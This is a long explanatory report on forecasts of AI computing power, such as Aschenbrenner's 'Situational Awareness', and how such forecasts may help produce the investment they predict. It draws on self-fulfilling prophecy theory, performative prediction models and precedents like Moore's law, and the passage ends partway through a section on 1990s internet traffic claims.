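# Forecasts of AI computing power and the investment they help to bring about

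## What the forecasts claim and how they could affect their own outcome

Forecasts of AI computing power project how much computation companies will use to build and run artificial intelligence systems, and usually also what that computation will enable the systems to do. Since about 2018, researchers, investors and AI companies have drawn these forecasts as charts that extend a straight line of past growth into the future. People who want the growth to continue have used the same charts as a reason to fund it. If a forecast of very large spending helps to persuade people to spend, the spending that follows is weaker evidence that the forecaster understood the technology.

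Engineers use "compute" to mean both the work of training or running a model and the stock of chips that does the work. They count training compute in floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps, and compare totals in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimated that training compute for the largest models grows by a factor of about five each year, and calculated that the same pace until 2030 would give roughly 3,000 times the present amount. The forecast described below uses a rate of half an order of magnitude a year, which is a little more than a factor of three. Over four years, that rate multiplies compute by 100, while a factor of five each year multiplies it by 625.

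### Scaling laws

A forecast of compute is of interest mainly because researchers have measured some of what compute buys. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.5 billion, and recorded how badly each one predicted web text that it had not seen. Their measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, falls as the model gives a higher probability to the word fragment that actually comes next. When they had enough data and chose the model size to suit the budget, the loss L followed a power law in compute C:

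L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

The constant C₀ depends on details such as the model's vocabulary and has no deeper meaning, so the exponent is what matters. If a developer multiplies compute by ten, the constant cancels:

L(10C) / L(C) = 10^(−0.050) ≈ 0.89

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the prediction error, or loss, by about 11%. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, so the typical probability the model gives to the correct next fragment would rise from about 5% to about 7%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gets the same factor of a million from a published scaling graph and describes it as extreme diminishing returns.

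The pattern has been reliable, but small improvements take large increases in compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation at the upper end of their data, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Bengio and colleagues report that the pattern has since held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but they caution that it is only an empirical observation and may fail at untested scales. The formula does not predict how much money people will spend on compute, or what a model with 11% less error will be useful for.

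### "Situational Awareness" and its three kinds of claim

A forecaster has to supply those missing parts to get from a scaling law to a prediction about the future. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) supplies all of them. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, and by the time the 165-page essay appeared in June 2024 he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. By AGI he meant a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. The essay is a clear case of a compute-extrapolation forecast, which extends past growth in compute and predicts future capability from the extended trend.

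A forecast of AI computing power contains three kinds of claim. An input claim is about how much money, compute and electricity will go into AI. A conversion claim is about what capability a given amount of compute will yield. A payoff claim is about the revenue or economic effect that capability will bring.

Aschenbrenner set out his input claim in the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. He started from the cluster (a set of linked chips) that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, whose training finished in August 2022. Public estimates put it at about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, equivalent to roughly 10,000 of the later H100. At about $25,000 per H100, and with chips making up half the cost, the cluster would cost $500 million. He assumed the largest cluster would grow by half an order of magnitude (about threefold) a year, making it 10,000 times larger by 2030. That would cost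 $5 trillion at constant prices, but he also assumed that computing per dollar would improve by about 35% a year, which lowers the figure to around $1 trillion. For power, he allowed one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. He guessed that total world investment in AI would grow more slowly than the largest cluster, roughly doubling each year.

| Year | Largest training cluster, in H100-equivalents | Cost of that cluster | Power of that cluster | World AI investment in the year | Power for all AI, relative to US electricity output |
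|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 10,000 | about $500 million | about 10 MW | not given | not given |
| 2024 | about 100,000 | billions | about 100 MW | about $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | about 1 million | tens of billions | about 1 GW | about $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | about 10 million | hundreds of billions | about 10 GW | about $2 trillion | 20% |
| 2030 | about 100 million | over $1 trillion | about 100 GW | about $8 trillion | 100% |

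He called these rough back-of-the-envelope numbers, and this report compares them with results later. The last row would require four times the leading-edge chip capacity that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, had in 2024. It would also require as much electricity as the United States generates, though he did not expect all of it to be used there. His case for AGI does not depend on that row, because he thought a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would probably be enough.

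Other forecasters have made similar tables. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI development, projects that spending on AI data centres will rise from $270 billion in 2024 to $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Aschenbrenner's figure for 2024 is little more than half of the $270 billion, but he also forecast that total investment would pass $1 trillion a year by 2027.

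Aschenbrenner makes the conversion claim in the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, where he counts orders of magnitude of "effective compute", meaning raw compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. He likened GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student, and estimated that 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude separated them. He expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes such as giving models tools or letting them reason in steps, but could not place these on the same scale. He argued that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 made it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that accepting this required only believing in "straight lines on a graph".

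The graph's compute axis has a proper unit, and outsiders can estimate the quantity from chips and training time. The other axis, a ladder from preschooler to high-school student, is an analogy that Aschenbrenner himself called difficult and flawed. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* tries to measure ability in standard deviations of human ability, and estimates a gain of about one per order of magnitude of effective compute, with big error bars. One of the main pieces of evidence for that estimate is the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams for which the spread of human scores is known. At that rate, five orders of magnitude would mean a gain of five standard deviations, far beyond anything the exam scores can calibrate. Aschenbrenner also acknowledged that developers were running out of internet text to train on, and that progress might stall as a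 result.

Aschenbrenner also extrapolated revenue growth to support the payoff claim. Reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024, a doubling in six months. He wrote that if it reached $10 billion in early 2025, the same pace suggested that a large technology company could reach $100 billion of AI revenue around the middle of 2026. A tenfold rise at that pace actually takes twenty months, which points to the autumn. To show that $100 billion was plausible, he noted that Microsoft Office had about 350 million paid subscribers and that a third of them might pay $100 a month for an AI assistant, which would bring in about $140 billion a year. The growth rate comes from two data points at a start-up, and he applied it to companies many times larger. He acknowledged in a note that revenue could lag because firms might be slow to fit early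 models into their work.

These claims are worth keeping apart because one can hold while another fails. OpenAI discontinued its GPT-4.5 model although, as Bengio and colleagues point out, its technical improvement was consistent with the scaling laws. The measured gain was apparently not worth the cost of serving the model.

### How a forecast could help to produce its own result

A forecast could help bring about its own outcome in this way. A forecaster publishes a rising curve. Investors, executives and officials read it and conclude that larger models will be profitable, or that a rival will build them first, so they pay for chips, buildings and power plants. Engineers use the new hardware to train larger models, which predict better than the last generation, as the scaling law implies. The results fall close to the forecast. Readers take this as proof that the forecaster was right,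 and they resist the next, larger request for money less.

There is some evidence that the curves influence what people believe. According to Bengio and colleagues, scaling laws have been so consistent that many developers and investors use them to guide major investment decisions. This evidence is about the laws, not any particular essay or chart. The claim that more compute leads to better models rests on the measurements already described.

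The hard part is showing that reading a forecast leads people to invest, because the same money could arrive for other reasons. Aschenbrenner described a boom in which each order of chips, if it earns its return, funds a larger one. Companies in such a boom respond to their own sales and don't need to have read a forecast. The timing also complicates the claim that his forecast caused the investment. He reported that talk in San Francisco had already moved from $10 billion clusters to trillion-dollar ones during the year before he published. This is hearsay, and he called some of it gossip, but if it is roughly right, he was partly describing plans that others had made.

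He also argued that the United States should relax environmental review and burn more natural gas so that the clusters would not go to the Middle East. He wrote that the power constraint "can, must, and will be solved", which combines an estimate, a demand and a prediction. The chapter closes by hinting to investors that the market had not yet priced in what was coming for Nvidia and TSMC. To support his totals, he cited a market forecast by AMD, which sells AI chips, and reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was seeking up to $7 trillion for compute. AMD and Altman also stood to gain from the expectation of growth, so their agreement is weak confirmation of it.

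### Merton's definition, and whether it fits

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a *false* account of a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes the account come true. He illustrated this with a parable set in 1932, in which the Last National Bank is sound until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent and depositors ruin it by withdrawing their money. Because the account is false at first, it leads to what Merton called a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites the outcome as proof that he was right all along, although the bank would have survived without the rumour. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. Merton also noted the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes the prediction fail.

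The condition of falsity, taken literally, fits AI forecasts badly. An auditor could have checked whether the bank was solvent on the morning of the rumour, but nobody could have checked in June 2024 whether the world would invest $500 billion in AI in 2026, because that depended on decisions that most of the investors had not yet made. The forecast was also not obviously false, since by Aschenbrenner's account training compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year for a decade and a half.

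Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives a revised definition that fits this case better. It requires the belief to be false *or arbitrary*, where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. The belief that AI scaling would continue meets this definition if executives who expected scaling to stop would have built less, which is very probably true. But this shows only that beliefs about compute affect spending. Executives could have formed the same belief from their own test results and sales figures, so it is still unclear whether they would have believed and spent as much if nobody had published the forecasts.

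Biggs adds that in a self-fulfilling prophecy, at least some of those involved must get cause and effect backwards, thinking that their belief merely reflected the facts. This separates it from a convention. British drivers keep to the left because other drivers do, and they know that this is the reason. Some participants in the AI boom clearly understand that expectations move money. Aschenbrenner wrote of an "AI wakeup", when the world notices what models can do and investment surges. To the extent that investors see their own part in this process, the boom looks more like a convention than like Merton's bank.

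How much a forecast can affect its own outcome also depends on the kind of claim. Input claims are the most exposed to feedback, because they are about what people decide to spend. Conversion claims are less exposed. Investors' confidence doesn't change the exponent in a scaling law, although their money does fund researchers who find better algorithms, which count towards effective compute. Payoff claims resemble investment bubbles, which Biggs treats separately. In a bubble, later investors' money supplies earlier investors' returns, so belief in high returns fulfils itself for a while, until the collapse refutes it. Early AI revenue can therefore be weak evidence for payoff claims. In the year before Aschenbrenner wrote, Nvidia's annualised data-centre sales rose from about $14 billion to about $90 billion. These sales are income to Nvidia but spending by its customers, so they support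 the input claim without showing that anyone further down the chain has earned the money back.

### Four readings of the boom

People who accept the same spending figures can still disagree about what part the forecasts played. More than one of the main interpretations below may be right, since they concern different claims.

One interpretation is that the forecasters described a trend that was already under way. In that case, companies would have spent about as much without the forecasts, because revenue, competition and the measured gains from scale were driving the spending.

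If the forecasts raised spending above what it would otherwise have been, then publishing them caused part of the growth that now seems to confirm them, so the growth should not count in full as evidence of foresight.

Chip manufacturers, electricity companies, builders and AI developers each have to commit money years ahead. According to the coordination interpretation, the forecasts caused spending and were useful because they gave these groups a shared expectation, which let them make compatible plans.

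Under the overselling reading, the forecasts helped to sell capacity that demand will not justify. Bengio and colleagues make a weaker claim. They describe investments of hundreds of billions of dollars as "a bet on uncertain returns" while many enterprises struggle to adopt AI, and they warn that companies may cut spending sharply if the revenue does not come.

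## Theory: when a public forecast can make itself true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did, and so change the outcome it predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work on this problem, traces the first formal reply to two papers from 1954.

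Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which people hear and act on. They asked whether a public prediction could change events and still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the underdog. All three concluded that a correct public forecast exists if the response to it is bounded and continuous. "Continuous" means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

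The proof for a single quantity needs only a graph. Suppose a forecaster publishes a figure F for next year's AI investment, in billions of dollars, and companies and investors then spend I = R(F), where the response function R gives the spending that follows each possible forecast. Spending cannot fall below zero or rise above some maximum M. The graph shows the forecast on the horizontal axis and actual spending on the vertical axis, both from zero to M, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve of R starts on or above the diagonal, because a forecast of zero leads to spending of zero or more. It ends on or below the diagonal, because a forecast of M leads to spending of M or less. If the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal at some point, which mathematicians call a fixed point. Spending equals the forecast there, so a forecaster who publishes that figure will be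 right even after everybody has reacted to it.

This answers Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, but it does not locate the fixed point for the forecaster. Grunberg and Modigliani modelled a commodity market in which producers respond to a published price forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that their forecaster would have to know every equation of that market, including how much producers believe the forecast, because each degree of belief gives a different correct figure. He also cites a 1964 extension by Rothschild, in which the market price never settles if the public forecast is imperfect. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that under uncertainty a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow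 class of data.

### A linear model of feedback

AI forecasters do not know the response function, so it is more useful to ask what happens to a forecast that misses the fixed point. The simplest model is a straight line:

I = a + bF

Here b is the feedback strength, or how much actual spending changes when the forecast changes by one unit. If b is 0.5, raising the forecast by $100 billion raises spending by $50 billion. The constant a is the spending that would follow a forecast of zero. It is not what companies would spend if nobody published anything, because they would still form expectations of their own. Setting I equal to F gives the fixed point:

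F* = a / (1 − b)

The three cases below have the same fixed point, $400 billion, and in each of them the forecaster publishes $600 billion.

| Constant a | Feedback strength b | Forecast that would be correct | Actual spending after a forecast of 600 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 400 | 580 | 20 |

The error falls from $200 billion to $20 billion, although the forecaster knows no more about AI when b is 0.9 than when b is zero. A little algebra shows why:

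F − I = (1 − b)(F − F*)

The forecaster's mistake is the distance between the forecast and the fixed point, here $200 billion. Observers see only that mistake multiplied by 1 − b. A better-informed forecaster who published $400 billion would be exactly right in all three cases, but when b is 0.9, the careless forecaster would be wrong by only about 3% of actual spending. An error that small could easily go unnoticed in rough investment statistics.

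A higher forecast can also reduce spending, for example if investors take it as a warning of too much capacity. If a is 600 and b is −0.5, the fixed point is still $400 billion, but a forecast of $600 billion leads to spending of only $300 billion. The forecast is self-defeating, and its error of $300 billion is larger than the forecaster's original mistake.

Strong positive feedback also delays correction. Suppose the forecaster starts at $600 billion and each year publishes the previous year's actual spending as the new forecast. With no feedback, the forecast falls to $400 billion after one revision. When b is 0.5, it falls to 500, 450 and then 425. When b is 0.9, it falls to 580, 562 and then 546, and the excess over $400 billion takes about seven revisions to halve. Each year the forecast seems to need only a small adjustment, because it helped to produce the spending it is compared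 with. The example holds a and b fixed, but in practice a would change every year with technology, sales and interest rates.

### When more than one forecast can come true

A straight line with b below 1 has a single fixed point. Large investments may not follow a straight line, because a company either builds a chip factory or does not, and may build one only if it expects enough customers. Suppose spending is $200 billion if the forecast is below $400 billion, and $800 billion otherwise. Forecasts of $200 billion and $800 billion would then both come true. A forecast of $600 billion would lead to spending of $800 billion, so its author would seem to have been too cautious.

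The response in this example jumps at $400 billion, which breaks the continuity condition of the 1954 theorem. That condition is sufficient but not necessary for a correct forecast to exist. If a steep, unbroken rise replaces the jump, the curve also crosses the diagonal near $400 billion. The forecast at that crossing would be correct too, but unstable. If people revised their expectations in line with results, a small error would carry spending up towards $800 billion or down towards $200 billion, depending on the direction of the error.

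Palacio-Vera divides people into two types to describe the behaviour that leads to several outcomes. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who each want the road that others will avoid. In his model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not. The forecaster's main problem is then being believed. If a significant share of people are hermits, the main problem is understanding the situation well enough to make a correct private prediction.

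AI investment includes both kinds of behaviour. An electricity company that builds for data centres depends on them being built, and they depend on its electricity, so both have reason to act as trackers and build more when they expect the other to build more. An investor who fears a glut of computing capacity has reason to act as a hermit and invest less when others are expected to invest more. If tracking dominates, the boom could plausibly be a case of coordination, in which a forecast that people believe moves everyone from low investment to high investment. Spending of $800 billion would confirm only the input claim, that the money would be spent, and not the payoff claim, that the investment would pay off.

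If hermits dominate, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the example were reversed, so that spending is $800 billion when the forecast is below $400 billion and $200 billion otherwise. No forecast would then match the spending it produces. A forecaster who published last year's spending as this year's forecast would alternate between $200 billion and $800 billion and be wrong every year.

### MacKenzie's kinds of performativity

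These models assume a response. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how such a response arises in practice, with the theory of option prices as his case. He uses "performativity" to mean the capacity of a model or description to change the thing it describes. MacKenzie (2006) distinguishes cases where people merely use an economic theory from cases where using it makes a difference, and names a stronger form of the latter after the sociologist Barry Barnes. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, reproduces the full set of definitions, which the table applies to AI forecasts.

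| Kind | Definition | What it would mean for a forecast of AI investment |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | People in the economy use the theory or model | A board reads the chart before it votes on a data centre |
| Effective | Its use has an effect on the economy | The board approves a different sum because of the chart |
| Barnesian | Its use makes the economy more like the model | Total spending moves closer to the forecast |
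| Counterperformative | Its use makes the economy less like the model | Total spending moves further from the forecast |

A document in which executives cite a forecast proves only generic performativity, because they may have cited it to justify a sum they had already chosen. If so, b is zero in the linear model, however many people quote the forecast.

MacKenzie's main example is the Black–Scholes–Merton model of 1973. It calculates the value of an option, which is the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price in the future. Traders on the floors of options exchanges worked from paper sheets of theoretical prices. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) studied the Chicago Board Options Exchange. They argued that the theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used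 it for arbitrage, not because it had discovered existing price patterns. Arbitrage means buying what looks cheap and selling what looks expensive. If enough traders use the same formula to judge what is cheap, their trades push prices towards those the formula gives.

*Recovering Stochastic Processes from Option Prices* reports that tests from the early years of exchange trading more or less supported the model's account of how share prices move, but that S&P 500 index options have clearly departed from it since the stock market crash of October 1987. The model implies that all options on the same index with the same end date should reflect one level of expected volatility. After the crash, option prices implied different levels for different options.

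Option theory may itself have contributed to the crash. Some funds used a technique called portfolio insurance, which called for selling as the market fell, to limit losses as an option would. When many funds sold together, they could push prices down further. The model assumes that prices move without sudden jumps, so any selling that deepened the crash helped to violate that assumption. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* uses its title word only for failures of this kind, in which using a model creates facts that conflict with it, and not for models that simply fit badly.

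Mixon (2009) offers a rival explanation for the early success. He found that the volatility implied by option prices came much closer to the volatility that followed as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, and concluded that the opening was the main reason prices moved towards the model. The speed of the change supports his explanation, because traders would have needed time to adopt the formula and trade away the differences. However, MacKenzie and Millo argue that economists helped to make derivatives trading respectable again and so helped to create the exchange. Economic theory may therefore have changed prices mostly by helping to establish a better market, and less through traders' use of the formula.

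Mäki rejects the word "performativity" for these effects. The philosopher J. L. Austin coined "performative" for utterances such as "I promise", where saying the words is itself the act. Publishing a pricing formula does not make prices follow it in that way. People have to learn the formula, believe it and trade on it, and Mäki insists that these are ordinary links of cause and effect. Although his objection is partly about vocabulary, it implies that someone who claims a chart caused a data centre to be built has to show who read the chart, what they believed afterwards and what they paid for as a result. Mäki also points out that a theory can change what it describes and still be true of it, so evidence of influence does not by itself show that a forecaster was wrong.

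### Stable and optimal predictions

Computer scientists later met the same problem in machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which began the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey, gives the example of a bank that predicts a customer has a high risk of default. The bank charges that customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual remedy is to refit the model to new data, but the new data already reflect people's responses to the old model.

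The paper describes a predictive model by its parameters θ and writes D(θ) for the data that appear once people have responded to that model. A loss function ℓ measures how bad each prediction is. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with the data Z taken from D(θ)

A prediction is *performatively optimal* if it minimizes this quantity. It is *performatively stable* if no other prediction would do better on the data that this one brought about. Only the test for optimality takes into account that each alternative would have produced different data.

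A worked example from the paper shows how the two can differ. People come in two types, X = +1 and X = −1, and the model predicts that an event will happen with probability ½ + θX. Its true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the real difference between the types and ε is the influence of the prediction. The stable and optimal values are:

θ (stable) = μ / (1 − ε)

θ (optimal) = μ / (1 − 2ε)

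The stable value has the same form as the fixed point a / (1 − b). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable model predicts a probability of 75% for people of type +1, and the event then happens 75% of the time. The optimal model overstates the probability, predicting 83% for an event that then happens 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because its more extreme predictions move the outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict.

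A predictor can reduce its error by fitting the world as it is, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by moving the world to where prediction is easier, which they call steering. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that arrive at a stable point never contradict the model. In the threshold example above, forecasts of $200 billion and $800 billion are both stable and both have zero error, so accuracy gives no reason to choose between them, but a forecaster who sells chips would have a reason to prefer the higher one.

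Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated refitting settles down. Their condition is:

ε < γ / β

Here, ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. β limits how sharply the slope of the loss function can change as the data or parameters change. γ measures how strongly the loss function curves around its minimum, and so how quickly the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. When the condition holds, each round of refitting multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. With squared error in the linear investment model, β and γ are equal and ε is the size of b, so the condition requires b to lie between −1 and 1. The excess in the earlier example shrank by only a tenth a year because b was 0.9. If b were 1.2, each revision would take the forecast 20% further from the fixed point.

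If the condition fails, refitting may never settle, and even if it holds, refitting may settle on a poor prediction. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal points lie close together when predictions have a weak influence and the loss function is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples where these assumptions fail and the stable point is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. In some of them, refitting leads to the point with the highest performative risk. So a forecaster who revises carefully after every new result can end up with a prediction that agrees with the data but is far from the best available.

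### Newer results

Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that refitting converges for a broader class of problems if the forecaster also uses data from earlier rounds. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) drops the continuity condition of 1954. He proves that a forecaster can efficiently find valid public predictions however people respond, provided that outcomes stay within a bounded range. Predictions are valid in this sense if they are calibrated, meaning that they match outcomes on average, both overall and within chosen groups of cases.

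His method handles the reversed threshold, where no single forecast is correct, by letting the forecaster randomise. Suppose that the forecaster publishes just under $400 billion one time in three, which leads to spending of $800 billion, and exactly $400 billion the other two times, which leads to $200 billion. Average spending then matches the average forecast of about $400 billion, but every forecast misses by at least $200 billion. Perdomo proves that a forecast can pass every calibration test in a very broad class and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. He adds that someone who saw only the forecasts and results might conclude that the predictor was very good and had no influence on the outcomes.

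The guarantee also depends on repetition, because its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observed rounds. A bank that scores thousands of loan applicants has many rounds, but world AI investment has only one total a year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also note that in economic forecasting a single central forecast influences the aggregate, while machine learning models influence people through individual predictions. A published chart of AI spending is closer to the single forecast that Grunberg and Modigliani studied.

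*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice (2026)* links this mathematics to MacKenzie's typology and claims that machine learning systems in use are at least effectively performative. It rejects the search for a stable point and recommends continuous oversight by institutions. Its claim about performativity concerns systems that sort or score people. The claim does not carry over to essays about future compute, because executives are free to ignore those essays.

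### What determines the size of b

None of this work gives a value of b for AI investment. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions (2022)* treats releasing a prediction as an intervention, like giving a patient a drug. On that view b is a causal effect, and measuring it requires some idea of what would have happened under a different forecast. One forecast and one result are not enough. If the forecast was $600 billion and spending came to $580 billion, b could be 0.9 with a equal to $40 billion, or zero with a equal to $580 billion. With a forecast of $400 billion, spending would have been $400 billion in the first case and still $580 billion in the second.

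The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality (2026)* cites research on estimating such effects without randomised experiments, and on settings with several competing predictors. Both problems arise with AI investment, because no one can run a randomised experiment on the world economy and investors read many forecasts at once. The F in the linear model has to stand for a mixture of these forecasts, so any one essay has less influence than forecasts as a whole.

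It helps to split b into two parts. Suppose that investors form their expectation of next year's spending by giving the published forecast a weight w and their own prior view the remaining weight. Suppose also that each extra dollar of expected spending leads to r extra dollars of actual spending. Then:

b = r × w

If r is 0.9 and investors believe the forecast completely (w = 1), b is 0.9. If they give it a weight of one third, b falls to 0.3, and if they give it a tenth, b is 0.09. Evidence that expectations drive investment helps estimate r but not w. An AI developer with inside information may give an outside essay almost no weight, while an electricity company or a pension fund without it may rely on the essay heavily. So b could differ widely between groups of investors, even when they have all read the same chart.

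## Historical precedents: Moore's law, internet traffic and electricity for computers

Nobody has measured the feedback strength b for AI investment, but three earlier forecasts about computing show how a published trend can affect spending. Chip manufacturers turned a forecast of the number of components per chip into a shared production schedule. Telecoms companies built networks for internet traffic that grew far more slowly than some of them claimed. Two energy writers predicted that computers would soon use half of US electricity, a forecast that reached Congress but proved wrong.

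### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore was directing research at Fairchild Semiconductor when the magazine *Electronics* asked him where the chip industry would be in ten years. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, describes how he plotted the number of components on Fairchild's devices, from a single transistor in 1959 to about sixty components in 1965. The number had doubled roughly every year. He extended the line for another decade. Ten more doublings would multiply the number by about a thousand, to around 60,000 components on a chip by 1975.

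Moore made his forecast to persuade doubtful customers that integrated circuits, which put many components on one piece of silicon, would become the cheapest way to buy electronics. In *Gordon E. Moore*, Gibbs (1997) asked him whether he had believed the trend would last ten years. Moore replied that precision had not mattered to the argument he was making.

Chips followed the line closely until 1975. By Moore's account, the industry did not analyse its own pace in the early years, so deliberate effort contributed little to this first success. In a 1975 talk, he attributed a little more than half of the growth to larger chips and smaller components, and the rest to engineers' cleverness in removing wasted space. He expected that last source to run out. The contributions add on a logarithmic scale, so losing half of the growth slows doubling from every year to every two years.

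Moore predicted that a new kind of memory chip would postpone the slowdown in growth for five years. The chip failed because stray radiation from its own packaging erased stored data, and growth slowed at once. Moore was a founder of Intel and the industry's most authoritative forecaster, but his prediction did not help bring about five more years of fast growth.

Feedback is easier to see in the decades that followed. Companies noticed the pattern and tried to continue it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, then made it a formal goal in a roadmap, a dated plan of what future chips would require, with a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years. Schaller (1997), in *Moore's law*, found that the roadmap assumed as its baseline that the law would hold for the next decade and a half. Moore told Gibbs that the pattern also helped Japanese rivals, who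 became formidable once they saw that each generation of memory chip held four times as much as the last, because they then knew where the industry was going.

For *The coordination of investment in systems of complementary assets*, Miller and O'Leary (2002) interviewed 33 Intel executives and managers, read the company's capital investment manual and followed one generation of technology from 1996 to 2000. Intel had turned the doubling in Moore's law into an engineering target with a date. It introduced a new manufacturing process about every three years, and each one cut the length of a transistor to about 0.7 of its previous value, so that twice as many transistors fitted into the same area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5).

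The date mattered because the investments were complementary, meaning each raised the return on the others. Intel could not use a new process until firms such as Nikon had developed machines to print the finer patterns, and a faster processor was worth more if computer makers and software companies had products ready for it. Intel's managers used their own roadmap to coordinate these investments. They combined it with discounted cash flow, the standard calculation of what future income is worth today, and so valued each proposed chip as part of the whole plan. The Itanium processor, for example, was so large that making it on the process available in 1998 would have lost money. The project showed a positive return only because Intel designed it for the next process. Miller (2007), in *Mediating instruments and making markets*, later returned to capital budgeting as a link between science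 and the economy.

At Intel, the expected date of the next process changed the calculated value of a project, so the expectation had what MacKenzie would call effective performativity. It is harder to say how much less Intel would have spent without a shared trend, and this cannot be determined from a study of one company.

Moore also describes how awareness of the trend changed it. Once companies recognised that a new process arrived every three years, they began to aim for two, to get ahead of their competitors. Three years was therefore not a fixed point in the sense of the 1954 theorem. Moore considered this change strong evidence that such trends had driven the industry. By the law's fiftieth anniversary, according to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, he was saying that it had "almost" driven the industry instead of only recording its progress.

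Moore had reason to think well of his own law, and his account includes another motive for making transistors smaller. A company with an older process had higher costs and slower chips, so it would have wanted smaller transistors even if nobody had plotted the trend. The trend's contribution was to give the company an idea of how fast its rivals were likely to move.

Physics and demand determined how far this planning could succeed. Smaller transistors worked faster and let manufacturers cut more chips from each silicon wafer. Customers also kept buying. Memory prices had fallen by 80% in the year before Moore spoke to Gibbs, and manufacturers responded as they always had, by running their factories and waiting for new uses for the cheaper chips to emerge. Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, put the industry's growth at over 15% a year for several decades. A roadmap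 alone could not have funded Intel's factories, which cost more than $2.5 billion each by 1997.

By the time of Moore's 2006 chapter, the insulating layers in transistors were only a couple of molecules thick and leaked current, and capital costs were rising faster than revenue. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, lengthened the interval between chip generations from two years to about two and a half (Fortune, 2015). He still planned by a schedule, but over ten years the longer interval reduces the growth in transistor numbers from 32-fold to 16-fold. In 2022, according to Wikipedia's article *Moore's law*, the head of Nvidia called the law dead and the head of Intel disagreed.

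Moore's law also looks more accurate than it was because people kept changing it. Moore put the doubling time at one year in 1965 and two years in 1975. The economist Flamm traces the popular figure of 18 months to memory chips, which quadrupled in capacity every three years. Moore denied ever giving that figure. Mollick (2006) contrasts the praise for the law's accuracy with its actual performance, and describes how companies derive production goals from the law and then treat the results as confirmation of it.

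### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days came from UUNet, one of the largest internet carriers of the 1990s, and engineers usually credit it to Mike O'Dell, who worked there. Yu (2010) recalled in *off-topic*, a thread on a network operators' mailing list, that O'Dell had been describing UUNet's own traffic over a limited period. In an earlier message, quoted by Min (2010), she wrote that she had worked for UUNet and heard him present the figure.

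In April 1998 the US Commerce Department published the same rate for the internet as a whole, without either limitation. The Associated Press reported it as a government statement. The department's figure seems to have come from UUNet, directly or through others, because the numbers are identical, but part of the evidence for this is engineers' memories.

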